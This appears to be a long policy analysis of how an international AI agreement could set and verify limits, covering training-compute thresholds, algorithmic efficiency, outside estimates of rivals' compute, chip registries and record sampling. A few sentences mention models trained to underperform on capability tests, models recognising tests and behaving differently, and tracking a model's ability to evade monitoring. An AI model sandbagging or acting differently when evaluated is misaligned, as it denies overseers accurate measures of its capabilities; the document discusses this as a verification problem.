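Finally, each player in these experiments decided alone and anonymously. In a government, intelligence agencies may disagree about an alarm, and an official who wants to wait for a second alarm before retaliating has to persuade colleagues who don't want to wait. Political opponents can call the delay weakness, and the official may lose office if the rival turns out to have cheated. The players faced no similar risks from being lenient, so governments may well retaliate sooner than the players did.

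## Training-compute thresholds and the growth of algorithmic efficiency

The parties to an AI agreement, unlike the players in these experiments, would have to choose their own indicator. Most laws and draft treaties use training compute. The main weakness of training compute as an indicator is that the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year, so a fixed limit gradually stops separating dangerous from harmless training.

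### Why regulators count operations

Developers can calculate training compute in advance. Training a standard language model takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer knows both figures before the run starts, but can test capabilities only once there is a model to test. A regulator can ask for notice of a large run, and a treaty partner can object before it ends.

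Compute is also linked to capability. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute grows, by about 3% for each doubling. That relationship holds for a given training method. A developer who finds a better method can reach the same error with fewer operations.

### Scrutiny or breach

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though the developer may argue that its model is an exception. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its main threshold at 10²⁶, and President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also use 10²⁶. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues has much lower limits.

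| Text | Threshold (FLOP) | What crossing it sets off |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The developer notifies the European Commission within two weeks, tests the model, reduces its risks and reports serious incidents |
| US order of 2023 (rescinded) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer tells the government about its training, security and safety tests |
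| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | The developer reports critical safety incidents, and a large developer publishes a safety framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | A large developer publishes a safety framework and reports incidents within 72 hours |
| Draft treaty, lower threshold | 10²² | The state declares the run beforehand and accepts monitoring |
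| Draft treaty, upper threshold | 10²⁴, or 10²³ for further training of an existing model | The run is a violation |

Crossing the laws' thresholds only prompts scrutiny. A developer that trains a harmless model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP has to file reports but has done nothing wrong, so the harm from a false alarm (F in the response rule) is small and a low threshold does little damage. Crossing the draft treaty's upper threshold is a breach, so the parties only have to settle how many operations training took, not whether the model was dangerous. But some harmless runs then count as violations, and a dangerous model that needs fewer operations remains lawful.

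### How fast efficiency grows

Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. They first place models on a single capability scale. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, notes on an index that grew out of this work, explains that the method comes from item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so models can share a scale even if they took different tests.

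The yearly rate comes from comparing how much scores rise with compute and how much they rise with time. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten times the compute adds 10 points to a model's score, and that a model trained a year later with the same compute scores 7.8 points higher. The year's progress raises the score as much as multiplying compute by 10 to the power 0.78, or about six.

An earlier paper led by Ho, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that efficiency grew about threefold a year. It found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months, or yearly gains of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. That paper measured how well models predict text. The newer figure uses benchmark scores, which also reflect what developers do to a model after it has learned to predict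 text, and this is probably one reason it is higher.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested individual innovations on small models. Their experiments and a survey of other work accounted for an efficiency gain of less than 100-fold from 2012 to 2023, or about 1.5-fold a year, whereas the earlier estimates implied 22,000-fold. Most of the gap came from innovations that improve efficiency mainly in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which one design improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold in a run of 10²⁵. A covert project is likely to be small, so rates measured on the largest models may overstate how quickly its efficiency would improve.

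If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need 10²⁶ / gᵗ after t years. The table also converts the two-year figure into H100 chips running for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed. The original 10²⁶ FLOP run would take about 29,000 chips.

| Yearly gain | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years | H100s needed after two years | Months until a tenth of the compute is enough |
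|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 12,900 | 68 |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 25 |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 | 15 |

The rate is also unlikely to stay constant. OpenAI recently published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it does so. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger runs also lower the loss, so this is not a direct measure of efficiency. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives a range of four to ten times for the estimate and notes that capability measures did not speed up as much. A treaty that fixed one rate of erosion for a decade would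 rely on a quantity that may have changed within a few months.

### Leading models below the threshold

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 4 December 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan attributes this to algorithmic progress that has outpaced the growth of compute. Outsiders had also overestimated how much compute the models took.

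A model below 10²⁶ is not a "frontier model" under California's law, however capable it is. A state that had promised to stay below 10²⁶ could have trained most of Anthropic's 2026 models without breaking that promise. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), an online forum post, calls Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, and reports Anthropic's clarification that the totals include training after the pretraining stage. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. If they did, a 10²⁶ threshold would still cover the strongest models in the field but miss those just behind them.

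### What a training count leaves out

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted to favor whatever earned a good score. A compute count can include the operations this takes, as California's does, but it gives them the same weight as any others, even though their effect can be much larger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all the company's progress then came from later stages.

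Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, hides compute in a different way. If the larger model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the smaller one took 5 × 10²⁴, counting only the second run misses 98% of the total. B could even distil a model that belongs to a company in a third country, without ever carrying out a large run itself. For this reason, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered some models distilled from frontier models.

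The compute counted toward a training limit also does not include the compute used to run the model afterward. A model that solves a problem in 10% of its attempts will solve it at least once in 20 independent attempts 88% of the time, and if a computer can check the answers, that is almost as good as having a better model. Many copies can also divide up a large job. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so 10²⁶ FLOP would produce 5 × 10¹⁴ tokens, enough for about 300,000 copies to write 50 tokens a second for a year, ignoring the compute needed to read long inputs.

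These gaps mostly cause missed violations. Counting operations can also cause false alarms, because a wasteful run or a large weather model counts in full even if the result is not dangerous.

### Limiting loss or capability instead

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress. Under this proposal, developers would agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and stay within them until they reach a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A loss limit has the advantage over a compute limit that better pretraining methods do not erode it. When a method gets more out of each operation, the loss falls and the model moves closer to the limit.

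But two companies can report different losses per token for equally good models. Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose OpenAI's model has a loss of 0.90 and an equally good rival model uses 30% more tokens for the same text. The rival model's loss would be 0.90 / 1.3, or about 0.69. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70, so comparing the two losses directly would raise a false alarm. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could fairly easily solve this with a shared set of test data (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

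They worry more about cheating. A model could remain very capable without the letter Z, but if it gave that letter zero probability, its measured loss would be infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but probably not every subtler one. Kaplan also thinks developers could make the number worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article.

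Kaplan's other main objection is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. The table uses the figures Faisal reports for four OpenAI models and capability scores from Anthropic's internal index. The two limits are invented.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Under a loss limit of 0.88 | Under a score limit of 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | Allowed | Allowed |
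| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 (0.876) | 137 | Stopped | Allowed |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | Allowed | Stopped |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 | Allowed | Stopped |

If the parties wanted to stop models that score above 140, the loss limit would give one false alarm and miss two violations in four cases. It could also change how developers train models. 凤凰网 reports that Kaplan fears limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

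Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: the finished model's capability score, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two are closer to what the parties fear than any count of operations. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. *Epoch AI*, another page of notes on the index, explains that Anthropic's version relies mostly on its own private tests and that its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. A rival that could not run those tests would have to trust Anthropic's score or the auditors.

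Capability tests also have errors. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, has warned that agreements with capability triggers depend on accurate tests, and that evaluations are not on track to fill that role. Understanding AI describes how MMLU, a widely used exam, stopped being informative. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, but about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so an honest score can hardly exceed 93%. Above that point, the test cannot distinguish a slightly stronger model from a far stronger one.

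An accused party, by contrast, has to show that its model cannot do something, which requires tests that strong models still fail. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that few such tests are left. If so, a state that had complied might be unable to prove it. A cheating state could also train its model to do badly on the tests, or the model might recognise a test and behave differently, which Pachocki expects to become more common.

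### Lower limits and chip totals

The simplest remedy for erosion is to lower the compute limit on a schedule. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that AB 1, a California bill introduced on 7 December 2026, would lower the limit once, from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵. That would offset 15 months of algorithmic progress at sixfold a year, or 25 months at threefold.

Lowering the limit reduces missed violations but increases false alarms, because more harmless runs cross it. To schedule reductions in advance, the parties also have to estimate how fast algorithmic efficiency will grow. If they assume threefold gains a year and the true rate is sixfold, a run at the limit after two years achieves what would have taken 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start, so the limit misses dangerous models. If they assume sixfold gains and the true rate is threefold, the limit after two years is a quarter of the compute needed for the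 original capability, so the parties treat far weaker models as violations.

A falling limit also makes cheating more tempting. Larsen and colleagues describe this problem, called overhang, for loss limits. Companies keep discovering better methods that they are not allowed to use at full scale, and whoever breaks the limit can use them all at once. After two years of sixfold annual gains, a state that secretly returned to a 10²⁶ FLOP run would get 36 times as much from it as when the agreement began. Larsen and colleagues would also restrict research on better pretraining methods, though such research leaves far less physical evidence than a large training run. They still support even a simple loss limit, because it would gain time and others could improve it later.

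Counting all of a party's chips captures much of the computation that counting single runs misses. At 40% of peak speed, 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days and about 1.3 × 10²⁷ in a year. B could not have exceeded that total on those chips, whatever mix of pretraining, reinforcement learning and agents it ran. This caps the violations A can miss, but a limit on chips would also raise an alarm when B bought more of them to serve ordinary customers.

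Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, try to reduce such false alarms by limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to improving capabilities. In their example disclosure, that share is 64%. They estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration as AI improves AI) by about a year. Companies would log every workload, and an independent auditor would check the logs. In a longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that additional auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%.

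Someone also has to decide which work counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, deliberately prefer false positives, meaning they would rather count harmless work than miss work that should count. That is reasonable when the penalty is a smaller research budget, but it would be a poor rule for a reciprocal commitment in which one wrong classification could release the rival from its promise.

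### Compute as a first filter

A compute threshold could still identify which training runs should undergo a capability test. As an invented example, suppose the threshold flags 90% of dangerous runs and 20% of harmless ones, a test of the finished model flags 80% and 5%, and the errors of the two are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous runs caught | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold alone | 90% | 20% |
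| Either the threshold or the test | 98% | 24% |
| Threshold first, then the test | 72% | 1% |
| The same, once efficiency gains have cut the threshold's detection rate to 50% | 40% | 1% |
| A lower threshold that catches 99% and 40%, then the test | 79% | 2% |

Using the threshold and the test in sequence removes nearly all the false alarms, but a dangerous run that falls below the threshold is never tested. The threshold therefore has to be low. In the last row, lowering it doubles the number of harmless runs that need testing but raises the final false-alarm rate by only one percentage point. A threshold this low is suitable for prompting scrutiny but would be intolerable for establishing a breach.

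A lower threshold also lasts longer. If models currently become dangerous at D training operations, the threshold is L, and efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, developers can train dangerous models below the threshold after log(D/L) / log(g) years. If D is 10²⁷, a threshold of 10²⁶ lasts 15 months at sixfold yearly growth and 25 months at threefold, while a threshold of 10²⁴ lasts 46 months at sixfold and 75 at threefold. Nesov makes a similar point about Anthropic's disclosure. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the improvements of 2026 cut the compute needed by a factor of three, matching it still takes 10²⁶ FLOP, so monitoring large clusters would remain useful for models at that level.

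Another reply to backslashN's post concludes that covert projects are easier than treaty designers assumed, so a pause cannot last as long. The drawback of a low threshold is that smaller projects matter. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only about 290 H100s for 100 days. These would draw around 0.3 megawatts, a small fraction of what the undeclared 10-megawatt building in B uses.

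## How accurately outsiders can estimate a rival's training

A compute limit is useful only if A can tell how many operations B performed. Researchers have for years published estimates of this number for commercial models whose makers keep it secret, and a few makers have since disclosed information that can be used to check them. Comparing the two is the closest thing to a test of what A could learn about B without inspections.

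### How to estimate a hidden run

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research group that keeps a database of AI models, first explains how to estimate training compute from hardware. Analysts multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and their utilisation, the share of peak speed they actually reach. OpenAI stated that an early image model took about 2,500 days of work by a single V100, an older Nvidia chip that can perform 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. With an assumed utilisation of 30%, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ operations (FLOP). Large runs typically reach 30–50%, so the assumed figure can change the result by a factor of 1.7.

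If the developer has published the model's size and the amount of training data, analysts can estimate training compute by allowing six operations per parameter for each token. Epoch AI prefers this method because it doesn't require guessing hardware utilisation. Many large models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count in the calculation.

Secretive developers publish neither set of figures, so outsiders have to estimate compute from test scores. Analysts plot the scores of models with known training compute, fit a curve, and read off how much compute a model with the secretive developer's scores would have needed. This works only if the developer's methods are about as efficient as those behind the curve, and models trained with equal compute can now differ in capability. If B's methods are three times as efficient, a run of 3.3 × 10²⁵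 FLOP will look like one of 10²⁶ and could set off a false alarm.

Epoch AI grades its estimates of training compute by how far off they might be. It is 90% confident that the true figure is within a factor of 3 of a "Confident" estimate, 10 of a "Likely" one and 31 of a "Speculative" one. Its estimate for GPT-4, which rests on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time, is graded "Speculative". For an estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP with that grade, the 90% range is about 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

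### When developers disclosed more

In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, made the same point on X, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. He added that many of the year's models took far less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, revised his own estimate for the Opus 4 models within hours. He had put them at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and had worked out their size partly from what Anthropic would have to spend on running them to earn a plausible profit. His new figures show how small errors compound. If a developer uses k training tokens for each of N active parameters, the compute is

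6 × N × (k × N) = 6kN²,

so an error in the model's size counts twice. Nesov cut N from 650 billion to 450 billion and k from 120 to 60. The first change halves the compute and the second halves it again, which brings the total to about 7 × 10²⁵. He chose the new figures to fit the disclosure, and other combinations would fit it too. He also lowered his guess for Anthropic's next big run, the one it has postponed to January, from 6 × 10²⁷ to 1.5 × 10²⁷.

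An earlier estimate was also corrected downward. In his newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a new generation of models trained with about 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic then told him that the model was not that large and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

Both corrections come from one company, and companies choose what to correct. A developer may correct an overestimate of its compute to look efficient or to stay clear of a legal threshold. It has less reason to correct an underestimate, and a state that was breaking a treaty would have none. The known errors are therefore overestimates at least partly because developers are more willing to correct those.

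### How often a compliant rival would look guilty

Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP and about two thirds of estimates fall between half and double the true figure. This factor-of-two spread roughly matches Epoch AI's best grade, and a factor of four roughly matches the middle one. The table gives the chance that an estimate puts B over the limit.

| B's actual training run | Factor-of-two spread | The same, with estimates 1.5 times too high | Factor-of-four spread, no bias |
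|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ (complies) | 16% | 34% | 31% |
| 9 × 10²⁵ (complies) | 44% | 67% | 47% |
| 2 × 10²⁶ (violates) | 84% | 94% | 69% |

The first figure is for a rival at half the limit, which is one standard deviation below it. An estimate must therefore be more than one standard deviation too high to cause a false alarm, and 16% of a bell curve lies that far above the middle. The curve applies to the logarithm of the estimate because the errors multiply. If estimates are biased upward by a factor of 1.5, the same rival appears to be at 7.5 × 10²⁵, and the chance of a false alarm doubles.

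A could require a higher estimate before accusing B. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5% for a rival exactly at the limit, A would have to ignore every unbiased estimate below about 3.1 × 10²⁶. A would then detect a training run at twice the limit only 26% of the time, and B's run would have to be nearly ten times the limit for A to have a 95% chance of detecting it.

Averaging several estimates helps if their errors are independent. Averaging five unbiased estimates cuts the false-alarm rate for the rival at half the limit from 16% to about 1%. If all five share the 1.5-fold bias, the rate only drops from 34% to 18%. Analysts who study the same company tend to start from the same prices, leaks and chip counts, so they probably share much of their error. A could correct for a bias it knew about, but Anthropic's statement gives no general figure for the bias, and one measured on Anthropic might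 not hold for a Chinese developer.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known dispute over hidden compute began in December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published a technical report on its V3 model. DeepSeek reported that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export controls. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the training cost $5.576 million. DeepSeek stated that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data, but many readers took it for the whole cost of building the model. In late January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

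Outsiders could partly check the figure. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Given the reported chip-hours, the H800s would have averaged about a third of their peak 16-bit speed, which is within the usual range. (DeepSeek did much of the work in an 8-bit format, which has twice the peak speed, so utilisation measured against that peak is half as high.) Anyone can confirm the model's size because DeepSeek released the model. But the token count and the chip-hours both came from DeepSeek, so their agreement could not rule out a false report.

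Rivals suspected that DeepSeek had far more chips. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s but could not discuss them because of the export controls. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips, but counted several related types, including H800s and H20s that Nvidia had been allowed to sell to China for a time. OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models.

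Even the largest of these chip counts was compatible with the reported cost, since a company can own 50,000 chips and train a model on 2,048 of them, the number in DeepSeek's report. The difference would matter for a treaty that limited training runs to 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% of peak speed, 2,048 H800s would need almost four years to reach that limit, while 50,000 H100s would need about two months and could pass it before the next quarterly review.

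DeepSeek's researchers clarified some of this in September 2025, when they disclosed in a *Nature* paper on R1 that the extra training that turned V3 into R1 had cost $294,000 on 512 H800s. They also acknowledged that the company owned A100s, an older chip under export controls, and had used them for preparatory work.

How many chips DeepSeek had, and how it got them, remained in dispute. In June 2025 an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large volumes of H100s despite the controls. Nvidia replied that its review pointed to lawfully acquired H800s. That December, The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled newer Nvidia Blackwell chips, and Nvidia said it had seen nothing to substantiate such smuggling. Analysts have since turned to a leaked transcript of remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek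 Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* uses it partly to examine what the company could realistically do with the compute it reports.

DeepSeek left out the cost of research, which is hard to estimate from the final run. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research compute in filings when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI compared this spending with the cost of the companies' final training runs, expecting companies that follow the leaders to need fewer experiments. MiniMax's spending matched that expectation, but Z.ai's did not.

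### Models that outsiders never see

Outsiders can estimate a model's training from test scores only if they can test the model. Kaplan's chart of Claude models includes three that Anthropic had not released, dated August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. OpenAI's chart also includes an unreleased model from November.

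Developers may never release some models. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had a "Model 2" for internal use only. On a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. On the company's general capability index, it was only 1.5 points ahead, about a month of normal progress. Mowshowitz suspects that this lead understates Model 2's capability because Anthropic built the model for a narrower purpose. A rival that judged Anthropic by its public models would have missed the system most useful for building the next one until Anthropic chose to disclose it.

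### What satellites and power readings add

A training run needs a building, chips and electricity even if the model is never released. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is among the largest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to estimate that the campus has up to 286 megawatts of capacity for AI equipment. It puts the campus's computing power at roughly 7% of that of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world.

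Epoch AI judged one building there to be operating because its structure was complete and some of its cooling tower fans left coloured streaks in the image. A satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment, so a moving fan blade appears in several places. Counting the cooling equipment gives an estimate of how much heat the building can shed, and therefore how much power its computers can use.

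To estimate computing power from electrical power, an analyst needs to know which chips are installed. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that 170 megawatts of equipment at the site provides as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, assuming the chips are two of Huawei's models. An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts at peak, so an analyst who wrongly assumed Nvidia chips would have estimated about 133,000 H100s, 65% too high.

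The workload is even harder to estimate. If all the chips worked on one job as efficiently as H100s do at 40% of peak speed, Horinger could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks. It could also spend the whole year answering customers' questions, and the same fans would be running. Huawei's documents describe servers designed for both training and inference, and Cottier and Bye expect the campus to have a diverse set of users.

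Uncertainty also grows with the area that A has to watch. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) point out in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells its own count of over 24 gigawatts across more than 1,000 sites. Horinger's 170 megawatts is 0.7% of that. If A watched only the famous AI companies, it would miss much of the world's capacity, since Epoch AI thinks the best-resourced developers together probably still have less than half of all AI compute.

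Company accounts, like satellite images, don't show what compute is used for. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs for July to September 2026 at just under $10 billion. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours. At DeepSeek's figure of $2 an hour, that would cost $140 million, or 1.4% of the quarter's spending. An outsider would need a breakdown by use to find such a run. Anthropic has started to publish one in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and plans to have its outside evaluators monitor such figures.

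### What intelligence agencies might know

Governments have sources that public analysts lack, which may include sharper and more frequent satellite images, intercepted messages, informants and files taken from a rival's computers. The United States can also consult its own export-licence records and ask Nvidia whom it sold to. An engineer who works on a training run knows roughly how large it is, so a government could learn its size from one well-placed informant or one intercepted progress report, but not from images of the building's roof.

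The public does not know how much of this the agencies have. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses the hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible estimate of China's compute, but argues that the government cannot know how China uses that compute without a scheme that makes sellers identify their customers. An agency could easily be well informed about one laboratory and ignorant of another.

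Secret evidence is also difficult to use against a rival. The official who accused DeepSeek in 2025 may have had excellent intelligence, but the public saw only an anonymous statement and Nvidia's denial. If A dropped its restraint because of evidence it could not show, and that evidence was wrong, B could not explain the error.

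## What verification methods could establish, and at what error rate

From outside, A can estimate how many chips B has and how much power they draw, but can learn little about what they are computing. An agreement could require B to open its buildings, keep records or let A attach instruments. According to Baker and colleagues, B would have to show both that its declared computing follows the rules and that it does no undeclared computing. Undeclared computing could run in a known data centre or a hidden one. A meter in the known data centre can't detect work in the hidden one, so an agreement would need several methods at once.

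In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, are similarly cautious in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026). They describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and say that the mechanisms vary in maturity.

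| Method | Claim it tests | Access A needs | Maturity | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | B has no uncounted chips | Makers' sales records and owners' reports | Feasible for new chips, incomplete for old ones | Scrapped, resold or mislabelled chips |
| Site inspection | A building holds the chips B declared | Entry to the site | Usable now | Swapped equipment, errors in paperwork |
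| Sampled training records | The chips' activity matches declared training | Chip logs and training records | Small prototypes | Lost files, rounding differences |
| Power, network or telemetry readings | The chips are not training | A meter on site, or protected readings from the chips | Tested on single chips and servers, simulated for whole sites | Lawful work with a regular rhythm |
| Recomputation in a joint facility | The declared model did the declared work | Stored data and a facility both sides trust | Pilots under way | Differences between chips or software |
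| On-chip security | The chip ran approved software | Chips with protected keys and logs | Some features on sale, but not secure against states | Failed updates, faulty chips |
| Embedded evaluators or whole-lab inspection | Staff are not doing forbidden research | Offices, code, messages and logs | Two companies have promised evaluators; inspection by a rival state is only a proposal | Permitted research that resembles forbidden research |
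| Whistleblower programme | No employee knows of a breach | A protected way to report | Usable now | Mistaken or malicious reports |

There seem to be no published false-alarm rates for registries, site inspections, on-chip features, embedded evaluators or whistleblower programmes. The measured rates come from tests based on power draw, telemetry or a model's outputs.

### Counting chips and visiting sites

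For a registry, chip makers report each sale, owners report each transfer, and inspectors compare the chips in a data centre with the list. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that production is so concentrated that auditing the main suppliers would show both countries how many chips exist. Chips sold before the agreement are harder to count. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) noted that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands, and that governments might not be able to find them all.

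Even small errors in a chip registry could cause a false alarm. Suppose a registry lists a million H100s and 0.1% of the entries are wrong because owners scrapped or mislabelled chips. A would find 1,000 chips missing in a country that had hidden none. A could not safely ignore the gap, because 1,000 H100s could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month.

Site inspections can settle some of these discrepancies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which drafted the treaty, says in its *Summary* of the report by Scher and Thiergart that inspectors could count chips, look for tampering and install cameras almost immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspections as "currently deployable", but says they take a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously.

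Between visits, a chip could show roughly where it is by answering messages from servers at known locations. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within a 10-millisecond round trip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because network congestion can make a chip look farther away than it is. MIRI adds that a well-resourced attacker could copy the secret key that identifies a chip and fake its location.

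These checks apply only to chips that someone has declared or found. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* predicts that inspectors will know about the large clusters, and describes small secret ones as the main risk.

### Sampling the records

Shavit proposed an early way to check what the counted chips had computed. Each chip's built-in software occasionally saves a copy of the part of the model in the chip's memory. The owner keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors choose chips at random, and the owner has to match each saved copy to a recorded run. The two sides then check that retraining from the record would produce that copy. If a copy matches no declared run, the chip may have worked on a hidden one.

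Inspectors need not check everything. If a share s of the records would reveal a violation, n random samples find at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

If 1% of records would reveal the violation, checking 300 records has a 95% chance of finding it. But if honest records fail the check 0.1% of the time, a fully compliant rival has a 26% chance of failing at least one of the 300 checks. The table compares three ways of handling these false alarms. It assumes that errors are independent and that a follow-up check confirms 95% of real violations and 1% of false alarms.

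| When A treats the result as a violation | Chance of finding the violation | Chance of accusing a compliant rival |
|---|---|---|
| After any failed check | 95% | 26% |
| After two failed checks | 80% | 4% |
| After a failed check that a follow-up confirms | 94% | 0.3% |

The follow-up removes almost all the false alarms and hardly reduces detection, as long as it uses a different test, because a faulty chip would probably fail the same test twice.

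Detecting rarer violations takes more samples. If B hid a run on 290 of its 100,000 chips, enough for 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, a random sample of 300 chips would include at least one of the 290 only 58% of the time. A would need to sample about 1,030 chips to reach 95%. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 3,200 samples detect misreporting in 0.1% of records with 96% confidence. But if each sample had a 0.1% false-alarm rate, a compliant rival would also have a 96% chance of failing at least one of the 3,200 checks, so a single failure would be almost no evidence of a violation.

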